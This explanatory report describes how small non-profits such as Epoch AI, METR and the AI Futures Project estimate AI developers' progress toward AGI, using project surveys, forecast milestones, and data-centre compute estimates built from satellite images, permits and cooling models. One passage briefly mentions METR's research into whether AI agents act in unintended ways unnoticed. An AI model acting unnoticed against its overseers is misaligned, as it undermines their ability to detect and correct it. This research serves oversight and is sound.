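# How small safety organisations estimate other AI developers' progress toward AGI

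## Who estimates AI developers' progress from outside, and why

A handful of small non-profit organisations try to estimate how capable the leading AI companies' systems are and how close those companies are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that can do most of what people can do. Working mostly from outside the companies, they assess data centres from satellite images and building permits, read company accounts and job adverts, and test the systems that the companies sell. They use this evidence to make estimates and forecasts. Analysts call conclusions from such lawfully obtainable material open-source intelligence, a term unrelated to open-source software. Occasionally, a company also gives one of these groups internal access.

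### The basic terms

The companies make *models*, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters. Training a model means adjusting those numbers, in a long automatic process, against huge quantities of text and other data. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit of computing capacity, would need roughly 40,000 years to do this running at 40% of its peak speed. Outsiders like to use training compute because more of it has generally meant a more capable model, and because it requires buildings, electricity and money that are hard to hide.

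A *frontier developer* is a company whose models are among the most capable in the world at the time. Epoch AI currently estimates how much computing power five of them use: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Researchers compare models using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems.

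How much outsiders can learn about a model depends on how much access its developer gives them. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*, run it on their own machines and examine how it works. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. They have no access to an *unreleased model*, though the developer's staff may already be using it. Access determines whether outsiders can check even basic facts, such as a model's size. OpenAI has not published the size of its closed model GPT-4o, so *Progress Report* (2025), by the AI testing group METR, cites Epoch AI's estimate of "around 200 billion parameters". By contrast, anyone can count the parameters of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

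AGI has no agreed definition. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) uses the term for AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2011), who set out to measure progress toward AGI, adopted a description of it only as "a provisional starting point". METR instead writes about systems that could take over most human work, such as managing a company at a profit or inventing a new technology. It removed finding and fixing new security holes in software from its list of examples once AI systems could do it.

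None of these wordings specifies when a company has reached AGI, so two analysts can agree on every measurement of a developer and still disagree about whether it is close. Some forecasters therefore predict a narrower milestone. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a METR researcher's model of AI timelines, which predicts when AI will do nearly all AI research and development, a milestone that one could check.

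### Four organisations and their means

Epoch AI, which collects data on AI, began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who wanted more rigour in the field "in place of the hype and vibes", according to its *Making sense of AI*. At the time of an early report to donors, it had 13 staff and a grant of $1.96 million. The grants listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), now total about $48 million, nearly half of it from a single grant in October 2026. With this funding, Epoch AI maintains free databases of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems, as well as of benchmark results, data centres, chip sales, and AI companies' revenue and staffing.

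Epoch AI also works for companies it studies. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, as *What is Epoch* acknowledges, and Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have each been clients or partners. Before accepting such work, Epoch AI asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything publishable. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares. Calling it a safety organisation is slightly loose, since it takes no position on AI policy or on whether AI progress is good for the world.

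METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has mainly tested what AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) can do. More recently it has studied whether agents might act in ways nobody intended, and whether anyone would notice. It has 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, besides its leadership and a policy team. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced its first large grant, which came through a philanthropic initiative housed at TED. For 2026 it sought around $5 million for each of its three main lines of work. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, though it makes "significant" use of free access to the companies' models.

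The AI Futures Project is a team of seven that writes forecasts. It says its main funders are the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a narrative scenario of a race to AGI, and also maintains a quantitative forecasting model. One of its researchers specialises in the production and use of AI chips.

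The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) has a background in risk analysis and social science. In 2017 and 2020, it surveyed who was trying to build AGI. The second survey covers 72 projects, according to GCRI's *Artificial Intelligence*.

These groups share data, methods and a funder. METR uses Epoch AI's figures, and the two worked together on a software engineering benchmark. The METR researcher's timeline model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Epoch AI, METR and the AI Futures Project. If all three reach a similar conclusion about a company, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among three unconnected groups would be.

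Governments, commercial analysts and the developers themselves also make such estimates, with different resources. Governments have intelligence services and can pass laws that oblige companies to hand over documents. They still come to the non-profits for expertise. Epoch AI has advised the British technology ministry and the European Union's AI Office, and METR has a technical assistance contract with the AI Office. Commercial analysts sell to investors and industry, and much of what they find is available only to paying clients. Epoch AI, though a non-profit, has also done commercial research for the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia, at prices meant to match those of industry consultants. Developers know their own numbers exactly but have to estimate their rivals' from outside, though they are well connected and can hire a rival's staff.

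A small non-profit, by comparison, is free to publish and may have a reputation for impartiality. It has no power to compel anyone, and it struggles to pay staff. Elizabeth Barnes of METR explains that checking developers' increasingly complex safety arguments takes researchers who might otherwise work for those developers, so METR has to compete with them for talent.

### Competitors, and a group that meant to be one

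The developers under observation compete with each other for customers, chips and researchers, and several of them hope to reach AGI first. Most of the organisations that watch them build no frontier models and are not in that race. However, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation devoted to the dangers of advanced AI, originally intended to develop AI itself.

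Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. A note in *The Plan to Singularity*, written after the founding, envisages "a seed AI designed by a private research team". A seed AI is a program that can understand and improve its own code. In an announcement that the Foresight Institute posted around 2001, the Singularity Institute said its long-term purpose was to build the seed AI that would become the first AI to surpass humans. In the meantime, it was starting to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". Friendly AI was its name for AI with reliably benevolent goals, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how one might design it.

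On this view, it mattered a good deal who was ahead, though at first the institute was relaxed about it. It expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle the safety problem. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, quoted the institute's statement of this and objected that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. By 2011 the institute was less relaxed. Its staff told Karnofsky (2011), who was assessing it for the charity evaluator GiveWell, that their mission was to ensure that friendly AI came before the unfriendly kind. They were reluctant to publish anything of general use for building AGI, because it might help the wrong project. The institute then cost about $500,000 a year, and a team to build friendly AI, once the groundwork was ready, might have cost several million.

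An organisation in that position has an interest in its rivals' progress because it needs to know how much time it has. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) lists "Estimate prospects for AGI development" among its many research tasks, but gives no method for doing so. The institute seems to have dealt with rival projects more through persuasion and recruitment than measurement. Its staff told Karnofsky that Google's AGI team had hired a friend of their community, and offered this as a sign of outside approval.

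In a conversation of October 2013, which MIRI (2014) published under its new name, Yudkowsky still described the mission as "just go do it", but he allowed that a safe AGI need not come from "MIRI's basement", as long as it came from a project that had worked with extreme care from the start. He had little hope of making a careless project's system safe by handing over results when the project was close to success. Dario Amodei, one of the sceptics in the room, who now runs Anthropic, supposed at one point that somebody, probably Google, might build a vision system as good as the human visual cortex "within 10 or 20 years". Like today's outside estimates, his remark included a company, a capability and a date, but it was based only on a well-informed person's hunch.

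MIRI has since given up the idea of building AGI. By 2024 it had put policy and public communication first, and it now argues for an international halt to the development of AI smarter than humans.

### What the estimates are for

These groups, which aren't building AGI themselves, make estimates to inform other people's decisions. For example, a legislature might want safety rules to apply only to companies that train models above a certain compute threshold. It would need to know how many companies a given threshold would cover, now and in a few years. Epoch AI gives this as an example of work it would do. It might estimate how many developers the rule would affect and point out that the threshold must rise for the rule to stay narrow, but it would not recommend the rule.

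Companies' own safety policies raise a similar problem. METR prototyped an approach in which a developer strengthens its safeguards as its models reach certain measured levels of capability, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. Such a policy does little if nobody can tell whether a model has reached a given level, and the developer has a commercial reason to think that it has not.

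Safety researchers need estimates to time their own work. The 2013 conversation at MIRI was partly about this. Yudkowsky thought that safety had to be designed into a system from the beginning, which means starting long before anyone is near AGI. Jacob Steinhardt answered that the more technical safety research people do, the later in a system's development they can apply it. If Steinhardt is right, the best project for a researcher today depends on how far along the developers are, because a programme that needs fifteen years is a poor choice if AGI is three years off.

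Another reason to estimate progress is to warn people. METR argues that once the danger is obvious, events could move too quickly for anyone to respond, so the world needs early warnings backed by evidence. The AI Futures Project takes its forecasts directly to the public. In an appeal for funds, it proposed to keep meeting members of Congress and appearing on major podcasts. It also considered writing another ending to *AI 2027* in which AGI arrives later, to make clear that it was not confident in the early date.

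These purposes ought to affect how readers interpret the results. A group that hopes to alarm policymakers could be tempted to predict early dates for AGI. The AI Futures Project has policy recommendations to promote, and its research lead, Thomas Larsen, previously founded an advocacy organisation. A group that sells services to developers, as Epoch AI does, could be tempted to be polite about them. This doesn't show that either group's estimates are wrong, but it is a reason to prefer estimates published with the calculations behind them.

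### Who holds the evidence

The main obstacle to these estimates is that the companies hold the most important evidence. Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100 chips and about 1.1 gigawatts of power. But satellite images and permits do not show how Anthropic divides its computing between training the next model, running experiments and serving customers, how good its unreleased models are, or how much those models already speed up its own research. A forecast of when a company will reach AGI probably depends more on these factors than on the size of its data centre.

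Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, someone should have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the summer of 2026, a year after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. But a summary that includes polling data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4, which used a fifth of that compute, as the largest training run. Growth may have slowed, or the entry may be out of date, but it seems at least as likely that companies have trained larger models and not published enough for anyone to estimate their training compute.

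Safety organisations can ask developers for the information they lack. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release, and in October 2026 it assessed how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Its plan for judging risk across the industry relies in part on "information requested from the companies", in the words of its 2025 progress report. But the companies can refuse, and they decide what to show. According to METR's *Why donate?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot Frontier Risk Report, on the danger from AI agents that developers use internally. SpaceXAI, the fifth company whose computing Epoch AI tracks, is not listed as a participant.

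## Choosing which developers to watch and what to measure

Anyone who wants to estimate AI developers' progress must first decide which developers to include. Epoch AI tracks the computing power of five companies that already make leading models. GCRI instead tried to list every project that aimed to build AGI, however small.

### Listing projects by their stated aims

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 AGI projects. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, Baum searched 11 technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of conference proceedings and two online lists, and ran keyword searches on Google. For each project, Baum recorded the institution type, country, size, any military connections, whether it published its source code, its goals for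 AGI, and how much it engaged with safety.

Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020 and found 72 active projects across 37 countries. They added searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They counted a project as active if it had posted any visible update in the previous three years, even one that showed no technical progress, since such progress might be kept private. They judged size mainly by full-time staff, from about five or fewer ("small") to 50 or more ("large"), and checked LinkedIn when a project did not list its people.

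Most of the rise from 45 to 72 came from better searching. Of the 39 projects new to the list, 24 had already been active in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues revised the 2017 count to 70, so the first survey had missed more than a third. Nearly all the projects it missed were small, and none were among the largest. The method therefore seems fairly good at finding the big projects, though its total counts are poor.

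The 2020 survey gives its total as a lower bound. The search was mainly in English, and six of the listed projects were already active in 2017 but had no public presence then, so perhaps another six were similarly hidden in 2020. Published descriptions may also differ from the facts. For example, 45 of the projects belonged to for-profit companies, but only three listed profit as a goal. The survey found no sign of a military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though it would not have detected a secret programme.

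The four largest projects in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) and OpenAI are still among the leaders in 2026. The other two, which set out to simulate brains, never became frontier developers. Facebook (now Meta) was listed for its CommAI project, which was not among the six largest. Anthropic and xAI did not yet exist.

A more serious problem was that Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on *deep learning*, the training of large neural networks, unless those groups said they were building AGI. There were too many such groups to examine one by one, and experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI at all. Today's frontier models all use deep learning. They set Google Brain aside as mainly a narrow AI group, although its researchers had helped to invent the transformer, the design behind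 modern language models. They also searched carefully for AGI projects at seven large companies, including Alibaba, and found none. Alibaba later released Qwen, a widely used family of open-weight models. Fitzgerald and colleagues did warn that the picture would look substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning.

A list of developers based on their stated intentions can identify ambitious groups early and include unusual approaches that no benchmark covers. In 2017, before OpenAI released its first GPT model, Baum listed DeepMind and OpenAI among the three largest projects. But such a list misses companies that build very general systems without talking about AGI, and it includes groups that merely like the label. Fitzgerald and colleagues set aside 39 projects that described themselves as working on AGI or something close to it but showed little or no such work, and suspected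 that some wanted attention.

### New laboratories with nothing to test

A list based on measured performance would include companies like Xiaomi, the phone maker, which has one of the best open-weight models but was not on GCRI's list. It would leave out new laboratories that have released nothing, several of which now have a lot of money. Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver founded in late 2025 after leading reinforcement learning at DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 without having published a model or a paper. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has no models, papers or products either, and a launch rumoured for August 2026 did not happen.

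In October 2026, FutureSearch, a forecasting service whose reports appear to be largely machine-written, estimated when each of six new laboratories would have a frontier model. It gives a spread of dates that can include "never". It gives Reflection AI a 10% chance of having a frontier model by June 2028 and a 50% chance by October 2031, and allows that a larger company might buy the laboratory first. For Ineffable Intelligence, the chance reaches 50% in 2036. Thinking Machines Lab does have models to test, but they score 25 and 26 on an index of general capability where the top five entries score between 54 and 58.

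FutureSearch considers what it can find out about a new laboratory, then moves the forecast date later because newcomers generally struggle to match established companies. This adjustment is reasonable, although xAI, which started in 2023, had carried out the largest known training run by July 2025. When a laboratory has published nothing, the forecast rests mostly on this adjustment, so an exceptional newcomer would get much the same forecast as the rest.

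The choice of what to measure also affects which developers are worth watching. Discovery Loop, another of the six, wants to automate machine-learning experiments and has no plan to build general-purpose chatbots. FutureSearch thinks Discovery Loop may never have a frontier model, but it could still be important if the main concern is AI that speeds up AI research.

### Four quantities that people run together

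Someone who says one developer is "ahead" of another might mean its resources, its released models, its unreleased models or its rate of progress. A developer can lead on some of these and trail on others.

Resources such as chips, money and staff limit what a developer can attempt in the next year or two, and outsiders can estimate them even when a company publishes nothing about its models. But resources are only inputs. Fitzgerald and colleagues used staff numbers as a rough proxy for a project's ability to build AGI, but warned that the proxy could mislead because talent, management and the choice of technical approach also matter. Ineffable Intelligence has a billion dollars, so it can afford to try something large, but outsiders can infer very little from that about how close it is to AGI.

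Released models are the best documented of the four because outsiders can test them directly. A test result shows the minimum a developer can do, but it may understate the developer's full capabilities because the developer decides what to sell and when. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a running list of signs of superintelligent AI, records that Anthropic "deliberately limited" one model's skill at the work that most directly speeds up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. An outsider who tested that model on AI research would underestimate Anthropic's capabilities in the area that matters most for forecasting.

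The capability of unreleased models is closer to what forecasters want to know, since a developer can use a model for its own research long before customers see it. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* dated its main milestone by what the leading company had developed internally, even if unreleased. Outsiders cannot test such a model, and even a perfect measurement would show only the developer's current capability. A report that the model exists also doesn't establish whether it is cheap and reliable enough to use at scale.

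A forecaster also needs a developer's rate of progress to turn its position into a date. The rate is not enough by itself, because a developer that is far behind may improve quickly by copying the leaders and then slow down. The rate is also easy to confuse with *uplift*, the factor by which AI tools speed up the people who use them, and with *AI R&D acceleration*, the factor by which the developer's overall progress is faster than its historical rate. AI R&D acceleration is normally much smaller than uplift.

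Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the difference. A model's capability depends on the amount of training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, two in total. If AI doubles the total to four while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three. It must therefore improve three times as fast as before. (Cotra's own range is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.)

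Software progress needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so output grows with the square root of labour, and tripling software progress with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the uplift has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that doubling overall progress now takes an uplift of roughly 10. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. Even without that assumption, a company whose staff work twice as fast with AI is making progress at much less than twice its old rate.

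### Milestones in place of AGI

After choosing a quantity to measure, a forecaster must choose which milestone to forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly uses narrower milestones instead of the term AGI. The table defines three of them in plain language, based on Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). "Research taste" is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

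| Milestone | Everyday definition | Exact test in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Using 5% of the company's computing, the AI alone is as productive as the company's present-day human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Using 1% of the company's computing, the AI matches the research taste of a staff whose members are all as good as its top researcher; it must also qualify as an AC |
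| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once |

These definitions are much clearer than "AI that can do most of what people can do", but they are still thought experiments, since no company is going to dismiss its engineers to test them. Forecasters therefore have to link each milestone to something they can measure. For the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project first used METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds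 to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, and Kokotajlo estimates that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20.

Anthropic uses a different kind of milestone in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and another for dramatically accelerating progress. As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, the acceleration threshold has two conditions:

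- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

This threshold concerns how fast the company is moving, so a company could meet it with models well short of an Automated Coder. The word "expects" also allows the company to meet it before any existing model does. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026, a day after publishing its view that its newest released model had not met the threshold, Anthropic told investors that the company had, based on its overall pace and expected future models.

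### How the choice of milestone changes the answer

Suppose that developer A's best model scores 100 on a capability scale, and that A's yearly gain has risen from 10 points to 15. Developer B's best model scores 60, and B's yearly gain has risen from 5 points to 11. A is ahead and its lead is growing. But only B has more than doubled its rate of progress, so if AI caused the speed-up, only B meets a threshold like Anthropic's. Using that threshold to decide which company is closer to AGI would therefore give the wrong answer.

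Developers' rankings can also change between the AI Futures Project's milestones. A developer that concentrates on programming might reach the Automated Coder milestone first but reach TED-AI later than a rival with broader models. Even two companies with identical models might become able to automate their coding at different times, because the test allows the AI 5% of the company's computing power, and the company with more chips can run more copies.

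Dates are just as sensitive. In the 2025 account of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo wondered whether an Automated Coder would need a time horizon, at an 80% success rate, of one month or a hundred years. A hundred years is 1,200 times as long as a month, so the horizon would have to double a little over ten times to get from one to the other. With steady growth at the four months per doubling that he estimated in April 2026, that would take almost three and a half years. That month he also cut his own requirement from three years to one, which brings the date forward by about six months at the same rate.

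The wording of a question can matter even more. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for full automation of all human occupations. One would expect the two to arrive fairly close together, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from how people respond to the wording.

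Changing milestones also makes old and new forecasts harder to compare. *AI 2027* used a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do as much as a company's coders would if each were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. In December 2025, an easier milestone, the Automated Coder, replaced it as the headline milestone. At the same time, changes to the model made its date for the superhuman coder three to five years later. A reader who compared only the two headline dates would therefore underestimate the change in the forecast.

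## Estimating a developer's computing capacity from satellite images, permits and accounts

Epoch AI estimates how many chips a data centre contains and how many chips each developer can use. It can estimate the first fairly well, but the second is harder because leading developers rent much of their capacity and share buildings with other companies.

### Finding and recognising a data centre

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, leads on data centres come from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. A lead may name only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the area, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers also find some sites by accident, as when they came across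 Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

Warehouses and factories can look much like data centres from above, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of features:

- cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, standing around the building or on its roof
- backup generators, usually diesel, in a row beside the building
- a substation, which in the United States looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it, and in China is often inside a building of its own

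Unlike a data centre, a warehouse generally has only lorries and loading bays around its edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Most of the features that distinguish a data centre are visible at 50 centimetres per pixel, but the small fans on some chillers are visible only in images sharper than 30 centimetres per pixel. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Epoch AI buys sharp images to count cooling units. It uses free Sentinel-2 satellite images, which are coarser but frequent, to work out when land was cleared and roofs were completed.

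Satellite images do not show the chips, and in late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number of chips, their type and their power use are all difficult to work out from images. The Federation of American Scientists report, written by someone who had worked on Epoch AI's project, accepts that the hardware is invisible but considers images good enough for broad estimates of capacity and for checking whether construction matches what companies announce.

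Permits can provide details that satellite images don't show. In the United States, a data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, though at the largest AI sites it is increasingly well below that demand. Applications may also include blueprints, the number of buildings planned and the owner's name. But a permit describes a plan, which the company may change, and some local governments don't put permits online.

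### From cooling equipment to chips

Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment limits how much computing it can do. Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then convert cooling into power:

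IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

*IT power* is the most electricity the computing equipment can draw. *Peak PUE* (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information. The *cooling overhead* accounts for heat from sources such as power supplies and lighting, and is between 1 and the peak PUE.

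Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the cooling model. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model uses these figures to predict a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry usually counts 3 gallons per minute as one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat. That makes 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, so the model's prediction was within 1% of the permit-based figure.

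This confirms the cooling capacity but not the computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 237 MW of IT power for the whole site. Before the third building opened, Epoch AI listed 158 MW for the site, which suggests about 79 MW per building. If the buildings are alike, the seven towers could remove more than two and a half times as much heat as the building's computers produce. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for chips that use more power. The formula alone would have put that building at 175 MW or more, so Epoch AI must have relied on other evidence for its figure.

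The next step is to turn power into chips. If the type of chip is known, the calculation is:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The *server overhead* covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The *IT overhead*, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. If a company discloses how many chips it has installed, Epoch AI can reverse the formula and multiply to get the IT power. It trusts this result more than an estimate from cooling, but companies seldom disclose their chip counts.

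Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip too. It looks at which chips the owner was buying and assumes that they go into service about three months after sale. For a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025, for example, it assumes the chips are Nvidia B200s. Some of its figures for who owns which chips come from its own data centre estimates, so to avoid circular reasoning it uses only the ownership figures that have an independent basis.

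The last step puts different chips on one scale:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. Two easy mistakes can each put the estimate off by a factor of two. Nvidia normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the figure but does not apply to most work, so an analyst has to halve the advertised speed. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, but people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 B200s, so counting two chips for each would usually double the true number.

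A data centre's computing capacity depends heavily on the type of chip it uses. Epoch AI puts the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at 1,037 MW of IT power, and Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, at 946 MW. But Colossus 2 has more computing capacity, equivalent to 1,112,000 H100s compared with New Carlisle's 818,000, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest chips.

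### Stargate Abilene from start to finish

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* covers an eight-building site in Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns. Epoch AI had six figures for each building's total facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. It settled on 147 MW, which it judged the most trustworthy and consistent value, rather than averaging the figures. The middle of the range is about 165 MW.

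Crusoe, which built the site, had reported the corresponding IT power as 103 MW per building. The ratio of 147 to 103 is 1.43, close to the default PUE of 1.4.

Epoch AI estimates that the first building holds 50,000 GB200s. Each chip draws 1,833 watts, including its share of the server. Multiplying by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives about 2,090 watts, so 50,000 chips need 104.5 MW, and the building's 103 MW is enough for about 49,300. Each chip is equivalent to roughly 2.53 H100s, so 49,300 chips make about 125,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 127,000. For all eight buildings, Epoch AI gives 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

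In September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings had been delivered to the customer, totalling 618 MW, or exactly 103 MW each. This is good evidence that the power figure is right, but it doesn't show much about how accurate an estimate from satellite images alone would have been, because Epoch AI already had Crusoe's number.

Estimates of when a data centre will start operating have proved less certain than estimates of its size. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its timeline showed 600 MW of capacity operating at Abilene from 1 April 2026. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI then moved its date for the next two buildings to late May, and for the last two from July to November.

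The November date comes from comparing images. In March, Building 8 looked roughly the same as Building 3 had the previous September, and Epoch AI estimated that Building 3 had needed seven more months from that point. But Epoch's revised date for Building 3 makes it eight months, which would push Building 8 back to late November. Building 7 is on the same schedule, so the date for a quarter of the site's million H100-equivalents depends on this comparison.

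### How large the errors are

When Epoch AI has another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, its cooling model's estimate is between 77% and 118% of that figure. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, the model's estimates were nearly perfect. These results probably make the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI found larger errors at first and then adjusted the model using some of the same reference data. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be between half and twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

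Epoch AI judges that, overall, 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. So if it estimates 100 MW, there is an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW. That is accurate enough to tell a giant site from an ordinary one, but not to rank two sites of similar size.

The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat, and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI noticed the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. The same mistake would be much harder to catch at a site where it produced a believable number.

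The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, though one building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main suppliers, so this gap affects estimates for a developer that analysts particularly want to measure.

Company statements can also be ambiguous. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counted 121 chillers at the Memphis site, enough for about 200 MW. SpaceX later disclosed in its share-offering prospectus that the first group of chips there had 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers alone, which implies 239 MW of IT power. If SpaceX meant IT power, the 239 MW figure is 14% too high.

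Epoch AI has not found every site. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) launched the database with 13 American sites, which had about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By December 2026, the database listed 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power. Comparing these sites with its estimate of all AI chips sold, Epoch AI calculates that they hold 46% of the world's deployed capacity, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the true figure is between 30% and 79%.

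The missing half probably includes many data centres below 100 MW, which are hard to find and attract little news coverage. A developer with a few very large sites is therefore easier to track than one that rents space in dozens of smaller ones.

### A trial in China

In the United States, researchers can use permits and company statements to correct satellite estimates. Fewer documents are available for Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings there. They excluded the northern zone as unlikely to contain powerful AI chips because it had far fewer cooling towers than the others. They then used the cooling model to estimate a combined IT power capacity of 286 MW for the remaining four buildings.

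Cottier and Bye looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", which form when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were running.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives those three only 170 MW, and 216 MW once the fourth opens. The 216 MW figure seems to be 286 MW adjusted for empty racks, since about 76% of the racks in the area's data centres are reportedly occupied and 76% of 286 is 217. A satellite image shows the size of the cooling plant but not how many racks are empty.

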